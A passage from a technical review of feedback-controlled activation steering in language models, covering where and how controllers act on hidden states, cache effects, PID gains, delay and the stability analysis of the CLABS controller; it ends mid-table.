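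Here h_k is the current hidden state at layer k and v_k is the direction that represents the property. If the target is 5 and the projection is 3.6, as in the earlier three-number example, the push is 1.4 times the precomputed vector K_k v_k. If the projection at another token is 5.2, the push is −0.2 times that vector. The push always lies along this vector, and the current state determines its size and sign.

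The quality of the gains depends on the matrices, which Skifstad and colleagues compute once, from average hidden states, and reuse for every prompt. To test whether the matrices can be reused this way, they compared matrices from 50 different inputs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones, where many steering methods act. They still describe the resulting error as small in practice.

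They also built a PID controller that measures its error on the current run, which allows a rough comparison with PID Steering. They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text:

| Model | No steering (%) | PID Steering (%) | PID on the current run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 |

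On the two smaller models, the difference between the controllers is well within the variation between runs. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the precomputed vectors did nothing useful, while the controller that measured the current run cut toxicity by about four fifths. Measuring the current run may explain the improvement, but that controller also sets its targets differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measurement.

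*LiSeCo*, by Cheng and Amo Alonso, reacts to the current run as well. If the current hidden state h at a controlled layer scores above the permitted maximum, the program adds:

θ = ((s_max − W · h) / |W|²) W

W holds the classifier's weights, and s_max is the weighted sum that corresponds to the maximum permitted score. If W is (1, 2) and h is (1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2 and the estimated probability of toxicity is 0.88. To lower the probability to a permitted maximum of 0.3, the sum must fall to about −0.85. The formula gives a push of about (−0.57, −1.14), which lowers the sum by the required amount. If the probability had been 0.2, already under the maximum, the push would have been zero.

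Cheng and Amo Alonso first formulated one problem covering all the layers, as A-LQR does. Solving it exactly would have required backpropagating through the model at every step, so they solve it separately for each layer. This keeps each classifier's score within its limits, but it may intervene more strongly than a plan for the whole model would.

Both *LiSeCo* and A-LQR start afresh at every token. For simplicity, Skifstad and colleagues leave transitions between tokens out of their planning and apply the same controller at each step. Neither method records past errors, so a small deviation that persists for fifty tokens gets the same response at the fiftieth token as at the first.

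## Choosing where to act, and how long an action lasts

A controller that reads the right signal in time can still have no effect, because the model may cancel its action before it reaches the output. In April, Malone halved the last hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B and got exactly the same text. Adding a vector to the same hidden state changed most of the words. An action therefore needs the right form and the right layer, and if it works, its effects can continue after the action ends.

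### Four forms of action

Most controllers use one of the operations described earlier: they add a push αv to the hidden state h, multiply h by a constant s, or remove the direction v, which is also called projecting it out. To project out a whole subspace, the program subtracts the projection on each of several perpendicular directions. A controller can also clamp the projection to a permitted range:

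h' = h + (c − h · v)v

Here c is the value in the range nearest to the state's projection, so a state whose projection is already in the range does not change. *LiSeCo* clamps a classifier's score in this way, and Eshraghi and colleagues clamp the projection after adding their push.

Adding needs a choice of scale. Hidden states get longer or shorter from layer to layer and from model to model, so a fixed α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid this by making the push proportional to the length of the current state:

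h' = h + α|h|v

With α = 0.5, the push is half as long as the state, whatever the layer.

After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more before scoring the vocabulary. Qwen3 uses RMSNorm, which works like layer normalisation but does not subtract the mean. It divides the state by its root mean square and then applies a learned scale to each entry:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(average of the squared entries) × learned scale

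The earlier example state (2, −1, 3) has a root mean square of √(14/3), or about 2.16. The table shows what each action does to that state, using the same v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and omitting the learned scale.

| Action on the last layer's output | New state | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, −1, 3) | (0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| scale by 0.5 | (1, −0.5, 1.5) | (0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| scale by 2.0 | (4, −2, 6) | (0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
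| add 2v | (3.2, −1, 4.6) | (0.97, −0.30, 1.40) |
| clamp the projection to at most 3 | (1.64, −1, 2.52) | (0.90, −0.55, 1.38) |
| project out v | (−0.16, −1, 0.12) | (−0.27, −1.70, 0.20) |

Normalisation removes the effect of scaling because its division cancels any constant factor. The other actions change the proportions between the entries, so their effects remain. Projecting out v also changes the middle entry from −0.46 to −1.70, even though that entry has nothing to do with v, because normalisation stretches what is left back to the standard length.

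Malone's stress runs on Qwen3-1.7B match this arithmetic. Malone compared runs with and without an intervention, from the same starting point, over five seeds. Scaling the final state by 0.5 or 2.0 did not change the next-token probabilities (the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, was 0.0000), and every token matched. Adding a random vector with the same norm as the state gave a KL divergence of 10.40 ± 2.78, and only 14.5% of the tokens matched.

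The 10.40 overstates the direct effect of the push. Each run continues from its own text, so once one word differs, the two runs are predicting the next word of different sentences. The token match has the same problem because one early change can make every later token mismatch. Both figures show that the addition affected the output, but not how strongly it acted at any one token.

Malone also projected out a random 64-dimensional subspace. This shifted the probabilities even more than adding did, and always ended in what Malone classes as a runaway. The result is odd because a random subspace of that size holds, on average, only about 3% of the squared length of a 2,048-dimensional state. Diverging texts may account for much of the effect.

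### Why scaling survives a few layers earlier

In February, Malone scaled the hidden state at the eighth layer from the end of Qwen2.5-7B, and the text did change. The next layer normalises its input too, but it normalises only a copy. Attention works on that copy and adds its result c to the running sum, which keeps the scaled size:

a = s × h + c = s × (h + c/s)

Scaling doesn't change the copy, so c stays the same but is added to a smaller sum. Scaling h by 0.4 therefore has the same effect on the mixture as multiplying c by 2.5 instead.

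Suppose the attention adds (1, 1, 0) to the example state. Without scaling, the sum is (3, 0, 3), which normalises to (1.22, 0, 1.22). If h is halved first, the sum is (2, 0.5, 1.5), which normalises to (1.36, 0.34, 1.02). The feed-forward part then receives a different input and produces a different output, as does every layer above it. Scaling down at a middle layer thus indirectly gives the later layers more weight than the earlier ones, and the effect on the text is hard to predict.

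Malone reports that the February result, in which different scaling factors led the model to different wrong explanations of flight, did not reproduce on Qwen3-1.7B because scaling has no effect at the final layer. But the April runs changed the layer as well as the model, so they don't show whether scaling has an effect eight layers from the end of Qwen3, which Malone did not report trying.

### One, two or three layers from the end

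After scaling was ruled out at the last layer, Malone switched to adding a vector and tested whether acting at an earlier layer would work better. The first attempt was misleading because the software required the controller to measure and act at the same layer, so moving the action to the second-last layer also moved the measurement. The average divergence signal improved by 1.7 standard deviations, but the controller had acted only once in five runs. The improvement came from measuring at a layer where the signal is lower.

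Malone then gave measuring and acting separate hooks and kept the measurement at the last layer. The action pushed the state back towards a reference taken from the first tokens of the run. All runs used the same prompt, a request for a sourdough recipe, with five seeds per row:

| Acting layer | Average divergence | Change from shadow mode, in standard deviations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
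| none (shadow mode) | 0.6732 | | 0 |
| last | 0.6537 | 0.11 better | 19 |
| second-last | 0.7057 | 0.19 worse | 22 |
| third-last | 0.6918 | 0.11 worse | 25 |

Malone concludes that acting at an earlier layer makes things worse, because the change accumulates as it passes through the remaining layers. The results are too close together to support this, since the largest difference is a fifth of the spread between seeds. The third-last layer also did better than the second-last, which does not fit a steady accumulation. Average divergence is a poor measure of success as well, because it rises at ordinary paragraph breaks. None of the three layers gave a clear benefit in the test.

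An experiment on the same model suggests that acting much earlier can work. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) adds a fixed direction at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, only at paragraph breaks, to stop the model from repeatedly rechecking its mathematics. The added vector is as long as the hidden state itself. On the full test set of GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, this cut generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Random directions of the same length, added at the same places, did not shorten the text and hardly changed accuracy on two sets of problems. So a large push in the middle of the network doesn't necessarily damage what follows, at least when the pushes are far apart.

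Vitenko's choice to act at about 70% of the model's depth was not finely tuned. In a small sweep on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, acting at layers 22 to 30 gave similar results, while acting at layer 18 had too weak an effect.

Another risk of acting early is that later layers undo a modest change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then copied the final token's hidden state from the intact prompt into the shuffled one. Copying it at one early layer gave less than 2% of the improvement from copying it at that layer and every later one. Attention in the later layers was probably still bringing in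 information from the shuffled examples.

Steering did work in the same two settings, but only with vectors much longer than the typical difference between the two prompts' hidden states, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering has a strong effect and tested only one task per model, so these ratios may not be typical. Still, if a controller's limits are based on how much hidden states normally vary, they could restrict it to actions that have no effect.

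### Two routes to later tokens

As described earlier, an action can reach later tokens through the KV cache or by changing which token the program picks next.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the effect of steering as moving vertically through layers and horizontally to later tokens. They argue that the two movements compound when a program steers at every step, so a steering change that is harmless once becomes too strong.

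The layer where the controller acts determines how an action can affect later tokens. A change to the last layer's output never enters the cache, because no later layer computes keys or values from it. It can affect later tokens only by changing which token the program picks. Under greedy decoding, a push that doesn't change the most likely token therefore has no later effect. Most of Malone's final-layer pushes that changed nothing were of this kind, and the few that did change something came at points where two tokens were nearly tied.

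A change at a middle layer enters the cache, and under the right conditions the cache alone can carry its effect. Shih and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a puzzle in which each move changes a hidden state of play, and had them write down the state after every move. They then edited the internal representation of one written state to encode a different value, leaving the written token unchanged. In two variants of the puzzle, the model's next answer followed the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come through attention to the edited token. In the first variant, cutting a single attention link removed 94% of the effect.

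That model had learned to attend to that specific token for that information. Ordinary prose has fewer such dependencies, so these figures are close to the largest effect a cached change can have.

Belitsky and colleagues write to the cache directly. After the model has processed the prompt, they add a precomputed vector to the keys and another to the values of the prompt's last token, once, at every layer:

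K' = K + c_k S_k

V' = V + c_v S_v

S_k and S_v are average differences between examples with step-by-step reasoning and examples without it, and c_k and c_v set the strength. No layer processes these stored entries again, so the edit doesn't grow in later layers. On a set of science questions, the edit raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering of hidden states left accuracy at 74.2%. But on GSM8K, the edit lowered the same model's accuracy from 68.5% to 67.2%.

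A controller can undo a cache edit later by subtracting it, because the edit is a plain addition. The words the model wrote in the meantime stay. Belitsky and colleagues do not pursue this advantage of reversibility.

### What remains after the controller lets go

Malone's February work includes an open-loop test of persistence. The program multiplied the hidden state by a fixed factor at tokens 1 to 80, stopped, and let the model continue. A second run started from the same state and received no intervention. With a factor of 0.4, the length of the hidden state changed like this:

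| Token | Unscaled run | Scaled run |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (last intervention) | 117.0 | 45.8 |
| 81 | 122.5 | 116.5 |
| 82 | 124.5 | 133.0 |

The jump from 45.8 to 116.5, which Malone calls a snapback, happened because the hook stopped shrinking the states. Dividing 45.8 by 0.4 gives 114.5, so the model had been producing states of normal length all along. The 133.0 that Malone calls an overshoot lies within the range of 112 to 138 that the unscaled run covered, so it needs no special explanation either.

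The text, however, did not return to its former course. Malone measured how far apart the two runs' hidden states were at each position, using the cosine distance, and computed a recovery ratio:

recovery = (average distance during the intervention − distance at the last token) / average distance during the intervention

A value of 1 would mean a full return, and a negative value means the runs ended further apart than they had been on average.

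| Scaling factor | Average distance during | Distance at the last token | Recovery | Tokens matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.169 | 0.393 | −1.331 | 31.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.466 | 0.560 | −0.202 | 5.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.494 | 0.440 | +0.108 | 5.6 |

Malone considers the first row the most important because the gentlest scaling had the worst recovery, and suggests that a gentle change lets the text settle into an alternative course. The ratio exaggerates the contrast because it divides by the average distance, which is smallest for the run at 0.90. That run also finished closest to the original and kept the most tokens. Each row is a single run on a single prompt, and the last distance comes from a single token.

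The solid finding is that none of the three texts reverted after the intervention stopped. Nothing in the model would make them revert, because after token 81 it still conditions on the 80 tokens that the intervention helped to write.

A short action can be enough to control a model's output. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. They compared this with steering at every token on four open models and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. The short interventions often kept much of the control over the output and did less harm to general ability. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Steering at every token still gave stronger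 control in several settings.

In the formatting tasks, the model writes its reasoning first and the answer at the end, yet an action at the start still influenced how it formatted the answer. Zhu and Zhu say they cannot tell from their experiments whether the effect came through the altered states in the cache or through the generated words.

They do work out how much stronger a single push must be to stand in for many. If the program adds λ times a vector at several tokens, the push at one of those tokens that has about the same effect on a later token's attention is:

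β = λ × (total attention weight on all the steered tokens) / (attention weight on the chosen token)

If the program steers 128 tokens with λ = 0.1, and the chosen token receives 5% of the attention that all 128 receive together, the single push needs a strength of 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. The formula holds when the push hardly changes the attention weights, and in the reported measurements it gave the closest match among the strengths tested. It covers only one attention layer, so it does not predict the effect on the finished text.

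### How much of the effect is in the cache

Vitenko separated the two routes that Zhu and Zhu could not. The test used 789 answers that the model had written under steering, totaling 1.93 million tokens. Vitenko ran each answer through the model twice, once with steering and once without, and compared each token's probability in the two runs. Because the text was the same in both runs, any difference at a token that did not directly follow a steered one had to come through the cache.

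About 1% of tokens came right after a steered paragraph break, and steering changed their probabilities by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 tokens changed by more than tenfold. In this setting, the action had nearly all of its influence through the one token it helped to choose, usually the first word of a paragraph. Steering still worked late in the answer. In an earlier test with a closely related direction, steering removed 99 to 100% of the paragraphs that opened with a doubt, up to the fiftieth paragraph.

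Steering at every token can go very differently over a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or negative reviews of art, in 30 conversations of 20 replies each, and kept the cache from one reply to the next. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table gives averages over the first three and last three replies:

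| Method | Expresses the concept (%) | Fluent (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference of averages | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| instruction in the system prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

Linear-AcT shifts and rescales each entry of the hidden state to match text that shows the concept. Xenos and colleagues' Contrastive Covariance Steering starts from a difference of averages and filters out directions in which unrelated concepts also vary.

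With the two methods that add a vector, the concept persisted but fluency declined, and the plain difference of averages ended in loops of repeated text. The written instruction left the prose fluent, but its effect on the content gradually weakened.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether altered states do lasting damage, but their steering rates were very different. Answers in Vitenko's study averaged about 2,400 tokens, of which roughly 24 had altered states. By the twentieth reply in the other experiment, a token could attend to as many as 5,700 altered states from earlier replies. Vitenko suggests that the edits may not have accumulated because they were so sparse. For a controller, the relevant rate is its duty cycle, the share of tokens on which it intervenes. Malone's February controller had a duty cycle of 55 to 81%, closer to constant steering than to Vitenko's 1%.

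The rate cannot be the whole explanation. Two methods in the table added a vector at every token of the same model, which kept most of its fluency with one and collapsed with the other, so the vector's direction and strength matter too. Xenos and colleagues also did not hold the text fixed. When a reply falls into a loop, the loop stays in the conversation, and the model may copy it from the text even without the cached changes. Repeating Vitenko's fixed-text comparison at duty cycles between 1 and 100% would show where the cached changes begin to matter.

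### Self-correction during steering

The text that a model produces under an intervention can also lead it to counteract the intervention. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain a topic while steering every token towards an unrelated one. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible account of probability, with the steering still on.

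The model restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered replies. It never restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of replies. McKenzie and colleagues counted only restarts that the model announced in words, so these figures exclude any returns to the topic that it did not announce.

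The model can correct itself without detecting that its hidden states were tampered with. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50%. Reading the off-topic words was enough to cause the restart, and continued steering mostly interfered.

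It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. In a test using 447 of these episodes, the model was steered from three different starting points, and its continuations were scored for relevance. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic words therefore account for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the correction's particular wording or from some internal process it sets off.

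A controller that pushes harder whenever the desired property fades would respond to a restart by increasing its push just as the model returned to the user's question. McKenzie and colleagues steered toward topics unrelated to the prompt and tuned the strength so that the first attempt usually failed. A controller whose goal fits the request should therefore encounter restarts less often. When they also instructed Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, the share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Developers often put similar instructions in system prompts for other reasons, and these could work against a controller.

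## Setting the strength of the response when it arrives late

A controller that responds too weakly leaves the text off target, while one that responds too strongly pushes it past the target and then has to push it back. The strength the loop can tolerate depends on how late the response takes effect. The simplest mathematical model of a feedback loop, which Eshraghi and colleagues use to analyse their controller, shows this.

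### A model with two constants

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) β0 + g u(t)

Here s(t) is the signal at token t, u(t) is the controller's action, and β0 is the level at which the signal settles without steering. The constant φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the signal's distance from β0 that carries over from one token to the next. If φ is 0.8 and the signal is one unit above β0, then without steering it will be 0.8 above at the next token and 0.64 above at the one after. The constant g is how far one unit of action moves the next reading. An action at token t first affects the reading at token t+1, so the model already includes the one-token delay that any loop across tokens has.

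In proportional control, the action is the error e(t) = s* − s(t) multiplied by a gain K, where s* is the setpoint. Substituting u(t) = K e(t) into the model gives:

e(t+1) = (φ − gK) e(t) + (1 − φ)(s* − β0)

The last term is a constant that affects the level where the error settles, but not whether it does. Suppose for now that β0 equals s*, so the constant is zero and errors come only from single disturbances, such as an unexpected word. Each token then multiplies the error by φ − gK, where gK is the share of the current error that the response subtracts from the next reading.

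With φ = 0.8, the error shrinks smoothly while gK is below 0.8, and at exactly 0.8 it is gone by the next token. Between 0.8 and 1.8 (which is 1 + φ), the factor φ − gK is negative, so the error changes sign at every token as it shrinks. Above 1.8, the factor is below −1 and the error grows with each correction.

A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback and Control* (2011) covers the case φ = 1 with the example of a robot that has to stop one metre from a wall. Here φ = 1 because the robot stays where the last command left it. At gK = 1, it reaches the target distance in a single step.

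### One more token of delay

Now suppose that the controller acts on the previous token's reading, as an entropy gate at a middle layer must. The action becomes u(t) = K e(t−1), and the error follows:

e(t+1) = φ e(t) − gK e(t−1)

To find out how such an error behaves, assume that it changes by the same factor z at every token. Then z² must equal φz − gK, or:

z² − φz + gK = 0

This equation has two solutions, whose product is gK. When gK is above φ²/4, the solutions are complex and the error swings back and forth around zero. Both solutions then have size √(gK), so the swings grow if gK is above 1. In the robot example, with gK = 1 and one step of sensor delay, the robot moves back and forth past its mark in a six-step cycle and never settles.

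With φ = 0.8 and gK = 0.9, the factor without the extra delay is −0.1, so the error falls to about a tenth of its size after one token. With the extra delay, the size of z is √0.9, or about 0.95, so the swings shrink by only about 5% per token. The angle of z is about 65 degrees, so a full 360-degree swing takes about 5.5 tokens. The table shows what happens to an error of 1 that appears at token 0, after a stretch with no error.

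| Token | No controller | gK = 0.9, no extra delay | gK = 0.9, one extra token | gK = 0.16, one extra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.93 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
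| 8 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.64 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

At gK = 0.9, the late controller does worse than no controller, even though the loop is stable in the mathematical sense that its swings die out. Over tokens 1 to 10, the average size of the error is 0.52 with the controller and 0.36 without it. The largest gain that avoids oscillation, φ²/4, reduces the average to 0.18 (last column).

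Longer delays tighten the limits further. For φ = 0.8:

| Extra delay | Oscillation begins above gK = | Error grows above gK = |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 (alternating signs) | 1.8 |
| 1 token | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| 2 tokens | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 11 tokens | 0.002 | 0.27 |

The readings in Bharadwaj's 24-token mean are about eleven tokens old on average, although a mean responds somewhat differently from a pure delay. The growth limit never falls below 1 − φ, which is 0.2 here. A controller with gK below that value is stable at any delay, because the signal's own decay removes more of the error at each token than the controller can add.

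### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

A gain that is safe at any delay leaves much of the error uncorrected, which becomes visible when β0 differs from s*. The model then keeps pulling the signal back to its unsteered level, and the constant term in the error equation no longer vanishes. Setting e(t+1) equal to e(t) gives the error that remains:

remaining error = (1 − φ)(s* − β0) / (1 − φ + gK)

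In the example with gK = 0.9, the remaining error is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18 of the gap between the unsteered level and the setpoint. The delay doesn't change this fraction. With gK = 0.2, half of the gap remains. Proportional control can't bring the error to zero, because at zero error the controller applies no correction and the signal drifts back toward its unsteered level.

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) shows the same trade-off in a simulated industrial process. Raising the gain from 1 to 2 to 5 reduces the remaining error from 0.5 to 0.33 to 0.17, but the response oscillates more each time, and the process becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

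An integral term removes the remaining error by adding up past errors:

u(t) = K e(t) + K_i × (sum of all errors up to t)

As long as any error remains, the sum of past errors keeps changing and so does the action, so the loop can settle only at zero error, if it settles at all. Suppose the unsteered level is 0, the setpoint is 1 and there is no extra delay. Adding an integral term with gK_i = 0.2 to the earlier example takes the error from 1 to −0.1, 0.03 and 0.011 over three tokens, instead of leaving it at 0.18.

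With one extra token of delay, the same integral term makes the loop unstable. Swings that shrank by 5% per token now grow by about 5% per token, because the integral term keeps correcting for errors that no longer exist.

Integral terms also cause a problem called windup when the action has a limit. Åström and Murray describe a car on cruise control that climbs a hill so steep that it slows down even with the throttle fully open. The sum of errors keeps growing although the engine can give no more. When the car is back at the right speed, the sum is so large that the throttle stays open and the car overshoots.

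A controller that sets a probability of steering has the same kind of limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose K is 1, K_i is 0.2 and the error stays at 1 for 50 tokens. The integral term reaches 10. If the text then goes past the target and the error becomes −1, the controller keeps steering every token for another 40 tokens before the integral term has fallen enough to bring the probability below 1. One remedy in the textbook chapter *PID Control* is to stop adding to the integral term whenever the action is at its limit and the new error would push it further past that limit. Another is to measure how far the requested action exceeds the possible one and use that excess to reduce the integral term.

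A derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. *PID Control* describes it as a prediction in which the controller extends the recent trend and responds to the predicted error. This could help with a late response, but it magnifies noise, and language model signals are noisy from token to token. If each reading carries independent noise, the prediction "last error plus the last change" has more than twice the noise of a single reading.

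The straight-line prediction is also wrong for this model, because a disturbance fades on its own. Adding a derivative term with a gain of 0.1 (multiplied by g) to the delayed example slows the decay of the swings from 5% to 4% per token. Åström and Murray likewise note that derivative action has little effect where delay dominates. They cite a survey of more than 100 boiler units in Chinese power plants, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only proportional and integral terms.

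A controller that knows φ and g can make a better prediction. It can calculate the current error from the last reading and from the action it has already taken, whose effect it hasn't yet seen:

predicted e(t) = φ e(t−1) − g u(t−1)

(When β0 and s* differ, the constant from the error equation is added.) Control engineers call a component that does this a state estimator. In the delayed example, the error would go from 1 to 0.8, which no late controller can prevent, and then to −0.08. The delay would cause one token of uncorrected error instead of a long oscillation. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the values used for φ and g.

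Experiments on language models have produced the textbook pattern, though across layers instead of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the average difference between two sets of prompts through a randomly initialised 150-layer model and through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Proportional correction alone left a lasting difference. Adding the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot first, which the derivative term reduced. They measured averages over many prompts, which are much smoother than readings from a single text.

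### The stability theorem for CLABS

Eshraghi and colleagues call their main controller, which sets the probability of steering each token, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering, or CLABS. The probability is:

p(t) = p0 + κ_p e(t) + κ_i ē(t)

The program clips p(t) to between 0 and 1. p0 is the baseline probability, κ_p and κ_i are the two gains, and ē is the running average of recent errors, in which the newest error has weight w. In the linear model, p(t) replaces u(t), since the average effect of a push applied with probability p(t) is g × p(t). Deciding at random whether to push adds noise but no bias. If p0 and κ_i are zero, the model reduces to the proportional controller above.

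Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability:

0 ≤ φ − gκ_p < 1

0 ≤ gκ_i < (2 − w)(1 + φ − gκ_p) / w

If both conditions hold, the expected error converges to a fixed value and the error's fluctuations stay bounded. The first condition keeps the proportional response from overcorrecting, so the error doesn't alternate in sign. The second limits the memory term, and a longer memory (a smaller w) loosens that limit.

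At the published settings (κ_p = 1.0, κ_i = 0.2 and w = 0.2), the first line reduces to g ≤ φ. The second becomes 0.2g < 9(1 + φ − g), which always holds when the first does, because the right side is at least 9 and the left side is below 0.2. The theorem therefore requires that a push raise the next token's reading by no more than φ standard deviations. This is stricter than necessary for stability. Working out the exact limit for the same gains gives g < 0.978(1 + φ), so with φ = 0.8 the loop is stable up to g = 1.76, while the theorem guarantees stability only up to 0.8.

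Whether CLABS meets the requirement is unknown, because Eshraghi and colleagues report no measured value of φ or g in the main text or the appendices. They instead test a grid of gains in an appendix. The sign of g is also unclear. They write that a controller calibrated without steering would steer too few tokens, which fits a positive g. But the reason they give is that each push lowers the alignment that later decisions respond to, which would fit a negative g and may be a slip.

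Measuring the constants is routine elsewhere. Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues, in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*, describe an IBM server whose administrators wanted to hold the number of requests in progress steady by changing the permitted number of connected users. Fitting a regression to data from test runs gave:

y(k) = 0.43 y(k−1) + 0.47 u(k−1)

Both variables are deviations from a normal operating point, so φ is 0.43 and g is 0.47. With these values, a proportional controller on that server would be stable up to a gain of 1.43 / 0.47, or about 3. The same regression should work for a language model. Eshraghi and colleagues already run a comparison method that steers tokens at random, and its data are suitable because the pushes don't depend on the readings.

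The missing constants also determine how well CLABS can hold its setpoint. The theorem's companion result gives the remaining error:

remaining error = ((1 − φ)(s* − β0) − g p0) / (1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i))

The running average settles at the same value as the error, so the memory term eventually acts like a small increase in proportional gain. Unlike a true integral, it can't remove the remaining error, but it also can't wind up. In the windup example, ē never exceeds 1, and the controller would stop steering as soon as the error turned to −1.

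With φ = 0.8, β0 = 0, p0 = 0.2 and the published setpoint of 0.75, the average remaining error is 0.06 standard deviations when g is 0.5, and the controller steers about 28% of tokens. When g is 0.1, the error is 0.41 and the controller steers 69%. Without the memory term, the error at g = 0.5 would be 0.07, so the term has little effect on it.

The integral term is meant to distinguish lasting errors from brief ones. Eshraghi and colleagues show that the controller multiplies an error that keeps the same sign by κ_p + κ_i, and an error that changes sign at every token by κ_p + κ_i × w/(2 − w). At the published gains, the multipliers are 1.2 and 1.02.

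In the experiments, they adjust p0 until the controller steers a chosen share of tokens, which changes what the linear model can predict. Averaged over a long text, the model gives:

average signal = β0 + g × (share of tokens steered) / (1 − φ)

The gains don't appear in this formula, so two controllers that steer the same share of tokens reach the same average signal, even if one picks its tokens at random. Eshraghi and colleagues also point out that if every push had an equal effect, it wouldn't matter which tokens received it. Any advantage that feedback has when the share is equal must therefore come from differences between tokens, which the linear model treats as noise.

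### What the linear model leaves out

The theorem applies only while the steering probability is strictly between 0 and 1, which is uncommon with the published gains. Readings are in standard deviations and κ_p is 1.0, so a change of just under one standard deviation takes the probability from 0 to 1. If the readings are roughly normally distributed and spread as widely as in the calibration text, at most 38% of them fall within a range that narrow. On the other tokens, the probability is 0 or 1, and a small change in the error has no effect. CLABS at these settings is therefore closer to a threshold rule than you would expect from its formula.

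Clipping also limits the damage from a gain that is too high. Because the probability can't exceed 1, the average signal can't rise above β0 + g/(1 − φ), or 2.5 standard deviations above its unsteered level when φ is 0.8 and g is 0.5. An unstable loop of this kind keeps switching between steering too much and too little, but the average signal stays bounded.

The response also varies from token to token, so a gain chosen for the average token may be too high for a sensitive one. With φ = 0.8 and gK = 0.9, a token where the push has twice the usual effect raises gK to 1.8. The factor is then 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the error changes sign without shrinking. With the extra token of delay, gK = 1.8 is well past the limit, and several such tokens in a row would make the error grow.

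Shafran and Geva found that a push can suppress the concept it is meant to promote, which is a harder problem. In the model, g is then negative and the error is multiplied by φ + |g|K. The error grows when |g|K exceeds 1 − φ, because each larger error triggers a larger push in the wrong direction. No positive gain fixes this. At φ = 0.8 and K = 1, the error grows if each push has a backward effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations.

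Finally, the model assumes that a small push has a small effect, but a language model chooses whole tokens, so a push either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it, which may greatly change the rest of the sentence. Eshraghi and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.1, where the most likely token is nearly always chosen, so intermediate effects are probably rare. The constant g is then an average over many tokens where the push has little effect and a few where it substantially changes the text that follows.

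## What happens when the controller measures its own effects

A controller that measures hidden states after changing them can oscillate even at a modest gain, because it responds to its own changes as well as to the text. Malone attributes the sawtooth in the February runs to this order of operations, but the published formula for the signal supports only part of that explanation.

### The February controller

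At each token, *observer* compares the three-token average of its composite score with two thresholds. These are the default settings, as Malone lists them in April:

| Average score | Status | Scale from the next token on | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.55 | stable | 1.0 (no change) | none |
| above 0.55, up to 0.85 | warning | 0.90 | 3 tokens |
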